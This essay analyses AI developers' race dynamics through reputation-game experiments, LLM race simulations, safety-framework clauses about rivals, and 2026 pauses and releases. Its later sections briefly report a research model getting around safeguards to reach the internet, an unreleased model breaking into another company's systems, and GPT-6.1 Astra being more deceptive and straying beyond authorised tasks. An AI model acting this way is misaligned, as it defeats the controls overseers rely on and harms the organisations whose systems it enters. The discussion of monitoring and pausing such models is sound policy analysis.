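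Downloadable models make tracing even harder. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can modify the model and run it privately. Nobody can recall it, and after an attack the damage may be the only evidence an investigator has. A developer that keeps its models on its own servers can search its logs and may be able to show that its model was not involved, but a suspicious public would have little reason to believe the developer unless outsiders could check the logs.

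## Tests with human players, with language models and in past markets

Whether a developer's record changes a rival's behaviour depends on how people interpret records and what they expect others to do. Economists have studied both in laboratories since the 1980s by having volunteers play reputation games. The volunteers are not executives and the stakes are small, but the experimenters know exactly what each player could see and earn.

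### Borrowers who repay to win trust

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) describes an eight-round game in which one player decides whether to lend to another, who then repays or keeps the money. Most borrowers earn more by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave each borrower a small chance of having payoffs that make repaying more profitable.

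This lending game is closer to reassurance than a price war is. Lending is like a rival's decision to hold back, because both are worthwhile only if the other side doesn't take advantage. A borrower gives something up by repaying, as a developer does by delaying a model.

The equilibrium resembles that of the chain-store game. Borrowers who would rather keep the money repay in the early rounds and default more often as the end approaches. After many repetitions of the eight-round game, players behaved roughly this way, except that borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the equilibrium predicts. Camerer and Weigelt calculate that this would be rational if lenders thought there was an extra 17 percent chance that a borrower preferred to repay, on top of the chance set by the experimenters. They call this extra belief a "homemade" prior because the players brought it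 with them to the experiment.

A homemade prior of that size can nearly halve the number of remaining entrants needed for deterrence. In the chain-store example with a break-even chance of 80 percent and a prior of 10 percent, that number was 11. It falls to six if entrants privately add 17 percentage points to the prior.

Researchers could use homemade priors to explain away any result that doesn't fit the theory. When other experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs in the same game, behaviour changed, but not in the direction the theory predicted, and homemade priors could not explain the difference. The lending game is therefore good evidence that people repay to win trust, but weaker evidence for the exact probabilities in the theory.

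### Fights in the chain-store game

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), one monopolist faced eight entrants in turn. Sane monopolists often fought all the early entrants, even when the experimenters had created no always-fight types, a case in which Selten's backward argument predicts no fights. But several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions failed.

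*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports an experiment at Princeton that used the same payoffs and had each defender face either four or eight entrants. Entrants knew that a defender had a one-in-three chance of being a type that always fights, and they could see how it had responded to every earlier challenge.

A sane defender earned 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 if it gave way and 70 if it fought. Fighting therefore earned it 90 points less than giving way, while keeping an entrant out earned it 140 more. A defender that gave way to all eight entrants would earn 1,280 points. If it fought the first three, kept out the next four and gave way to the last, it would earn 1,570.

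Once sane defenders start to fight only some of the time, these payoffs imply that the next entrant should stay out 64 percent of the time (90/140) and challenge the other 36 percent.

| If the defender has never given way | Predicted with eight entrants | Predicted with four entrants | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entrant challenges | 0% | 36% | Over 80% with four, and statistically no different with eight |
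| Sane defender fights the first entrant | 100% | Some of the time | Less than half the time in both |
| Later entrants challenge | 0% for the second and third, then 36% | 36% | Fewer than at first, and eventually close to 36% with eight |
| Sane defender fights near the end | Less and less often | Less and less often | More often than predicted |

Entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender that had given way before. Defenders that fought the first entrant earned less in that round and more in later ones. However, defenders did not fight more when they had more entrants to deter. In the first round, those facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight than those facing four.

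Part of the reason is that nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. One advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time". Other defenders kept fighting until the last round or the one before it. Players improved with practice, but even in their fourth game, sane defenders still gave way to the first of eight entrants about half the time.

Early entrants seem to have challenged so often because they expected many sane defenders to give way immediately. If half of sane defenders do, the first entrant meets a fight only two times in three. In the theory, a small chance that an incumbent always accommodates makes no difference, but here the share who gave way was close to half. Homemade priors about always-fight types can't explain the challenges, because they should have made entrants more cautious. When Tingley and Walter ran a one-round version,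 sane defenders chose to fight 8 percent of the time. Entrants who allowed for this would have put the chance of meeting a determined fighter at about 39 percent instead of 33.

A rival might similarly test an AI developer because it doubts that the developer's managers think several releases ahead. In the experiment, entrants lost points when a defender fought, and they became more cautious once they had seen this happen. This supports the idea that a record of fighting deters entrants, but it doesn't show that a record of safety tests would do the same.

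Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that Jung and colleagues simplified the players' choices so much that the results reveal little about real firms. An incumbent in these experiments picks "fight" or "give way", whereas a real firm sets a price. Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Hunting Unicorns?*, studied an incumbent that could respond to entry by cutting its price while keeping it above its costs. The threat of these cuts discouraged entry and let incumbents charge monopoly prices. Such an incumbent doesn't need a reputation for accepting losses, because entrants only have to believe it can cut its price and still make money.

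### Learning from a record, and hiding it

The standard equilibrium assumes that observers work out the whole game in advance. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tests a different model, in which short-run players such as lenders and entrants learn from experience. Some long-run players notice this and "teach" them by choosing actions that will bring gains later. The test uses about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-round lending and entry games.

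The teaching model predicted behaviour modestly better than an equilibrium model that allows for mistakes. In a later version of the work, *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (2005), it fitted much better than standard equilibrium models. Most long-run players were sophisticated enough to teach. Players' reported beliefs were very accurate, so overconfidence doesn't seem to explain their departures from the theory.

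If observers learn this way, a record deters them only after they have seen enough of it. That would explain why Tingley and Walter's entrants became cautious around the third round instead of staying out from the start. An AI developer's new policy should therefore have little immediate effect on its rivals, even if the policy is sincere.

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested the effect of visibility by varying whether short-run players could see a long-run player's past choices. A reputation could either help or harm the long-run player, as in the mechanic example of Ely and Välimäki. Visible records seldom did harm, but they helped less than the theory predicts.

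Players usually put the other players' interests ahead of their own reputation when the two conflicted. An honest mechanic, for example, might refuse to do the wrong repair even if doing it would make him look better to future customers. This makes a complete collapse of trust less likely than in the theory. It is less clear that the managers of a large company would put outsiders' interests ahead of its reputation.

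Experiments give only limited support to the idea that players cooperate so that others will take them for people who return cooperation. In a 1996 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment by Cooper and co-authors, only 25 percent of players behaved as that theory predicts. Tingley and Walter report that Andreoni and Miller found slightly more support when they varied players' beliefs about their partners' altruism. Some people cooperate because they like to, so it is hard to tell from cooperation alone whether someone is building a reputation.

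### Two companies in a race

None of these experiments involved a choice between speed and safety, but one by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player represented a technology company and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round.

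| | Competitor plays safe | Competitor plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. The fifth round and each one after it had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Losers faced no such risk.

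These rules give a player reason to exploit a careful competitor. If both players are safe for nine rounds, each earns 9 + 50 = 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, it wins the race and has 110.4 points before any setback. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that player's chance of a setback is 10 percent, so it expects about 99 points. As in the prisoner's dilemma, only the fear that the competitor would respond with unsafe moves could restrain a selfish player.

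People often made unsafe moves, and the maximum risk mattered less than expected. From the second round on, 64 percent of moves were unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, compared with 56 percent at both 60 and 90 percent. The results supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made beforehand: that play would be safer at 90 than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter.

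They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their competitor's last move. In one of their models, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the competitor had just played unsafe. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, that raises the rate to about 70 percent. Safe moves in the current race thus tended to be followed by safer responses, although a selfish player could have exploited them.

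The effect may be smaller than this, because two risk-takers paired together will seem to be copying each other. In a model that allows for lasting differences between pairs, the increase is only from 50 to about 57 percent for a player whose own last move was safe, and it narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Nobody randomly assigned the competitor's moves, so even a stronger association would not prove that one player's move caused the other's.

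The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, a player one step behind was more likely to choose unsafe than a player who was level. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would do so about 57 percent of the time when one step behind. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reverses and players who are ahead choose unsafe more often, possibly because people who often choose unsafe also get ahead.

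Players could see their competitor's moves, points and risk in the current race, but nothing from earlier races. The experiment is therefore some evidence that one player's caution can make the other more cautious, but it doesn't test whether a safety record changes a rival's behaviour. Showing half of the players how their competitor had behaved in previous races would test that. Only the winner faces the danger, so the game is also a poor guide to what rivals would do about a disaster that harmed both.

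### Language models in place of people

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models. Each model played against a copy of itself, with 60 players per model in the comparison. Pham and colleagues also estimated which feature of the race best predicted an unsafe move. In the table below, the percentages in the last column are that feature's share of the total predictive weight of the five features considered.

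| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Competitor's last move (48%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or deficit (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Competitor's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Competitor's last move (34%) |
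| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

Claude Opus 5 has no percentage because it played unsafe on almost every move at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Its competitor was a copy of the model that played the same way, so the competitor's last move added no information.

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same overall rate as people but responded very little to its competitor. Individual people differed from one another much more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found 11 groups. People appeared in all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe groups.

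Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the language models' instructions that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, human players' measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play.

The models also may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent about the current state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. This doesn't show that the other seven models had the same trouble, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that a model reasoned strategically.

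Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of competitors in a race grew from three to five. GPT-5-nano played unsafe on 16 percent of moves with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

These results are not a good guide to how executives would react to a rival's safety record, which the models had no information about either. The results would matter more if a company let a language model plan its releases, because the choice of model and the wording of its instructions might then affect the company's conduct more than anything its rivals had done.

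### Price wars in real markets

British shipping companies operated cartels openly around 1900, when no antitrust laws stopped them. Each cartel, known as a conference, had about five to fifteen members and controlled all scheduled shipping on its route. When a new company tried to enter, the members decided whether to start a price war or let it join. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) studies such decisions between 1879 and 1929 on routes from Britain to South Africa, India and the Far East.

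The cartels mainly fought entrants that were weak because they were young, small, inexperienced or short of money. They admitted some others without conflict. This supports the "long purse" theory of predation, in which a rich firm starts a price war because it expects a poorer one to run out of money first. In some cases, prices returned to exactly their previous level as soon as the entrant joined the cartel, although no ships had left the route. An ordinary change in supply and demand would not explain that.

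Scott Morton found little sign that the cartels fought to maintain a reputation. If they had, they might have been more likely to start a price war long after the last one, but the time since the last war made no difference. This is weak evidence against the chain-store theory, because entrants in Kreps and Wilson's model never forget a fight, so the incumbent doesn't need to remind them. The peaceful admissions are stronger evidence, because in the basic theory letting in one entrant would have destroyed a cartel's reputation for fighting everyone.

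The cartels could still have had a reputation for fighting weak entrants. This is hard to check because the records omit companies that stayed away, and a successful reputation would leave few entrants to study. *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (Podolny and Scott Morton, 1999) found that the cartels were 40 percent less likely to prey on entrants whose owners had high social status. Whether a cartel fought therefore depended partly on who was entering, as well as on what the cartel had done before.

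Other monopolists also fought entrants without clearly deterring later ones. According to Scott Morton, Southern Bell Telephone priced below cost where it faced rival networks, and by 1913 it had driven out or merged with most of them. The American sugar trust also priced below cost in the late 1800s, but only when this was relatively cheap. The clearest effect of its price wars was to lower the price it paid for entrants and small competitors. They may also have discouraged rivals from adding capacity later by strengthening the trust's reputation for fighting.

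Evidence on governments is divided too. Tingley and Walter cite Walter's earlier research, which found that governments with a reputation for toughness deterred later separatist movements. They also cite three studies of international crises in which a state's reputation had no apparent influence on how other leaders behaved.

The shipping cartels' situation was closer to that of AI developers than a laboratory game is, because the cartels met rivals of very different strength and could invite them to cooperate. But a developer that started price wars as selectively as the cartels did would target poorly funded start-ups and cooperate with its richest competitors, which are the companies best able to race.

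## Written policies and public statements of AI developers

AI developers publish some of their rules, whereas outsiders had to infer the shipping cartels' rules from which entrants the cartels fought. The largest AI companies have safety frameworks, which list the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. Some of these frameworks include clauses about competitors. These clauses, along with statements by executives and staff, are the most direct evidence of how developers say they would respond to one another.

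### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for doing so: OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among those who soon criticized the clause, according to Fortune (2025).

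The last condition keeps a developer's standards from falling below those of its least careful rival. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and two developers at 80 both have this clause. Neither could cite the other as a reason to do less. If a third company released a dangerous model with safeguards worth 40, both could drop to just above 40, provided they judged that this added little to the overall risk.

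Anthropic's clauses are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
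| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither of the promises to delay covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the field grows. If Anthropic had an independent 90 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each competitor, its chance of getting such evidence about all of them would be 81 percent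 with two competitors and only 53 percent with six.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. It recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry and states that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### How the promises have changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. The second version of its policy, published in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

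Anthropic replaced this approach with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

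*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The new clauses similarly give a developer that wants to carry on a reason to conclude that its lead is no longer significant, or that the evidence about its competitors' safeguards is not quite strong enough.

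The later changes are smaller. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The July version also clarified that the threshold for automated AI research is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. Because Anthropic intends this threshold to match its definition of "highly capable" models, the July change also affects when the promises about competitors apply.

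According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The company had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and this requirement has no exception for a race. On September 1, the company was still applying the existing framework, including its clause on rivals, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

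### What kind of player makes a conditional promise

A developer willing to accept any loss for the sake of safety would not need these exceptions. The promises may instead indicate that a developer is the reciprocating type, which copies its rival's last move. Reciprocating deters racing only if the rival can see what triggers a response and what the response is.

OpenAI's clause contains half of this strategy, because OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release but doesn't promise to restore them if the rival improves. OpenAI promises to announce this response, so rivals could see it. But the threat is probably weak. Lower safeguards hurt the rival only if they help OpenAI compete, and the rival keeps its head start while OpenAI confirms that the risks have changed.

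Anthropic's second promise rewards other developers for being careful, rather than responding to their carelessness, but Anthropic waits for them to go first. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for strong evidence about the rest, much like the firms in *Racing to Ruin* that hold out for the other to stop. However, Anthropic plans to publish evidence of its own safety work, which would make it easier for others to reciprocate. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations applies.

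Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead gives rivals mixed incentives. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, stops to work on safety, and considers a lead of more than two months significant. A rival that continues at its usual pace cuts the gap to two months after four months, and the promise lapses. A rival that works a third faster does so in three. If the rival stops as well, Anthropic has to keep waiting until it can show that the risk is contained, but the rival remains six months behind. The clause therefore encourages a rival to hold back only if it values the added safety more than the four months it could gain on Anthropic.

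### Pausing if everyone else does

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei also gave conditional support for a pause, which every competitor would have to join. Their answers imply that both men prefer everyone pausing to everyone racing, but so do players in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival needs to know whether either company would keep its word if it could race alone without being caught, and the answers don't show that.

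Anthropic described that temptation in a report on June 4, 2026. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic called the incentive to cheat "enormous", because a developer that continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". Goldstein points out that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, which would have to take part in any global pause.

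In July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

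The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that the letter called for the ability to slow AI development later, not for an immediate pause. One signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Another, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction.

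We can use Thomas's estimate in the earlier stag-hunt model if we treat it as the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Someone with that belief would want to abstain when the other side abstains if a catastrophe is more than 1.5 times as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, they would need to be only about 17 percent sure that the other side will abstain. But signatories don't usually decide when their companies train or release models, and an executive may think losing control is less likely or value winning more.

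The letter is better evidence about staff than about their employers. Employees who want a slowdown could make racing harder for a company by resigning or speaking out. A rival can't easily tell how strong this pressure is at any one company, because people from all the main competitors signed the same text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the letter's language, so it was not purely a challenge by staff to their employers.

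OpenAI's official position is similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing development through both joint action by developers and government measures that change their incentives. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed shared standards and independent auditors in September but insisted that pacing doesn't mean stopping. In November, the company again argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

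Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects this reasoning. He argues that the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because when one developer stops, it becomes easier for others to stop, but he accepts that the conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping first can also be worthwhile if the danger is high and the rival is likely enough to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree that stopping alone was rational, but he was much less confident in his disagreement than two weeks earlier.

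### The "race to the top"

Anthropic also claims that a developer can influence its rivals by setting an example. In this "race to the top", one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to keep up with its reputation, its customers or the expectations of its staff. Anthropic has written that it wanted its policy to give other companies a framework to draw on. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei welcomed seeing Anthropic's peers "come around to the same positions". According to a summary in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic also credits its policy with pushing OpenAI and Google DeepMind towards similar frameworks and with influencing laws in California, New York and the European Union.

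There is some documentary evidence that developers copy from each other's safety policies. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its framework that December. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced separate reports on what a model can do and on how well its safeguards work. OpenAI adopted both kinds of report six months later and acknowledged in a footnote that they parallel Anthropic's. In another footnote, OpenAI credited Meta's framework with helping to inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

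The copying may be shallower than it looks. OpenAI had already been publishing capability assessments under the name "Preparedness Scorecard", so only the safeguards report was clearly new. A company also gives up much less by copying a report format than by copying a delay. Developers wrote some later documents in response to legislation. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. If Anthropic helped bring about such laws, its example did influence competitors, but they are now bound by the laws themselves.

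Developers could also copy each other's exceptions. OpenAI's clause on rivals appeared in the same revision as the borrowed reports. Ten months later, Anthropic made its strongest commitments depend on what competitors do. Nothing shows that Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, and both companies may have been responding to the same competitive pressure. But during this period the frameworks became more alike in their reports and in letting developers do less when others do less.

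### Is safety talk a market strategy?

Critics doubt that Anthropic's warnings are mainly about safety. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, three days before publishing a report that called for a way to pause AI development. Anthropic supported its warning with figures that also advertised its technical lead to investors, such as AI writing more than 80 percent of its code. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to promote rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

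On June 9, five days after the report, Anthropic released two new models. Anthropic had proposed a joint, verified pause and argued that stopping alone would achieve much less, so the release didn't contradict its proposal, though Fudan University sees it as inconsistent with calling for a pause. However, a company that never intended to pause could also have made that proposal and then released new models.

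Anthropic has sometimes accepted large financial losses for its principles, which is the best reply to the critics. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Department of Defense remove contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The president told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defense secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said this would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Fudan University regards the dispute as part of the company's brand-building, but that would be a very expensive way to build a brand. The dispute is still weak evidence about racing, because a company can refuse certain military uses and still release models as fast as it can.

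Amodei has also asked for binding rules that would apply to Anthropic. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. This request suggests that Anthropic cares about more than speed, but it is weaker evidence of that if the rules would burden competitors more, as Sacks suspects.

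A race to the top is compatible with commercial motives and may even depend on them. If customers and investors reward safety, a rival has a reason to copy good practices even if its managers don't care about the danger. But it would copy mainly what customers and investors can see, such as published reports, and it might drop the practices once they stopped being profitable.

### Why rivals may discount statements

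While nobody is pausing, a developer gives up almost nothing by saying it would pause if everyone else did. Suppose 95 percent of sane developers and 80 percent of developers that would never stop would say this. A rival that initially gave a developer a 5 percent chance of being sane would raise its estimate to only 5.9 percent after hearing the statement, well below the 8.7 percent it needed to stop on an agreed date in the *Racing to Ruin* example.

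A public statement usually has several audiences. Anthropic's June report reached competitors, investors considering its shares, politicians considering new rules, and employees worried about their work. A rival can't tell which of them the company was trying to persuade. The company could have published the same report whether its executives believed it or wanted to please investors.

Developers can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a rival that relied on the old one might get no warning.

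Breaking a promise can still draw political criticism. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their past commitments to stop at certain levels of danger and demanding that they pause. Meta had promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Sanders also quoted a 2023 promise from a policy that Anthropic had replaced six months before the letter. Public promises may embarrass a company even after it withdraws them, but that risk did not prevent Anthropic from changing its policy.

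A rule that costs a company money every day is better evidence that it cares about safety. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its most capable models during training, which according to Constantin adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed. A developer that cared little about safety would be less willing to pay for this. But rivals can't easily check that the monitoring is running. OpenAI also introduced it after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems, which would have given even a developer that cared only about its own business a reason to watch its models more closely.

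## Observed releases, delays and rivals' reactions

A developer gives up more by delaying a model than by promising to, so a delay gives rivals better evidence to react to. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted, paused or delayed work on some of their most capable models. Deterrence, reassurance and pursuit each imply something about how a rival should respond to this kind of sacrifice for safety.

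| Effect of the act | Rival's next training run or release | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Later than planned | A threat the rival takes seriously, such as a price cut or the sudden release of a withheld model |
| Reassurance | Later than planned | The rival returns to its old pace if the developer does |
| Pursuit | Earlier than planned | Extra work in the area where the act revealed progress |
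| None | As planned | Perhaps new statements, but the same dates |

Each row compares what the rival did with what it had planned to do, but outsiders rarely know the plan. We are also unlikely to see deterrence in the cases below, because the developer never seems to have threatened anyone who raced.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger and larger versions over the next nine months and the full one in November. The delay cost OpenAI little revenue, because it wasn't selling the model.

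Other researchers could read how GPT-2 worked, and they reacted in opposite ways. That August, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted staged releases. The same month, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, arguing that withholding it achieved little because it was so easy to reproduce. OpenAI's example seems to have influenced some groups, but one group that disagreed was enough to make such a model available to everyone.

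### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, because it could have sold the model to its ordinary customers. Rivals could see the restriction, the warning about software vulnerabilities and the benchmark results, but not how much revenue Anthropic gave up.

OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity programme soon afterwards. It may have been following Anthropic's cautious way of releasing such models, or it may have been competing for the same security customers, which would be closer to pursuit. It may also have planned the expansion anyway, since the programme was already two months old.

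Sam Altman's description of the announcement as "fear-based marketing", made in an interview according to Ding, is not much better evidence. If Altman meant it, OpenAI probably didn't see the restriction as proof that Anthropic would sacrifice profit for safety, and so wasn't much reassured by it. But a company has a reason to belittle a rival's announcement whatever it privately thinks, and it could say the same thing whether it was speeding up, slowing down or changing nothing.

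Ding also describes a clearer case of one company reacting to another's progress. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The company itself explained what prompted the effort, so we don't have to infer the cause from the dates. The case shows that news of progress can quickly redirect a leading developer's research. However, the news was a rumour about mathematics, and a safety warning might not have the same effect.

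### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed its work three times between August and October. Axios reported the first pause in August, OpenAI gave the dates of the second in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and Reuters reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28.

| What OpenAI did | What it cost | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Announced on August 18 a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Up to two weeks of progress in that kind of training | That OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework |
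| Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 | Eleven days of work on those models | That a research model had got around safeguards and gained limited internet access |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Sales until its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November | That the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests |

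OpenAI says the September pause did weaken its competitive position, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). But these acts are weaker evidence of OpenAI's type than a delay without an incident would be. A developer that cared only about its own business would also stop to find out how a model had escaped its controls. It might shelve a model that was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, as the Wall Street Journal reported of GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers wouldn't want it.

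On September 12, less than four weeks after the first pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first reason it gives is that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, so Amodei did not present the call as a response to OpenAI's restraint. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

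In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement among competing labs. The labs agreed only in words, though, and are unlikely to have changed their training plans in an afternoon.

One practice from the essay did spread. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, whatever other companies did. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but it had another reason to act. On September 29, AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that encouraged similar steps across the industry.

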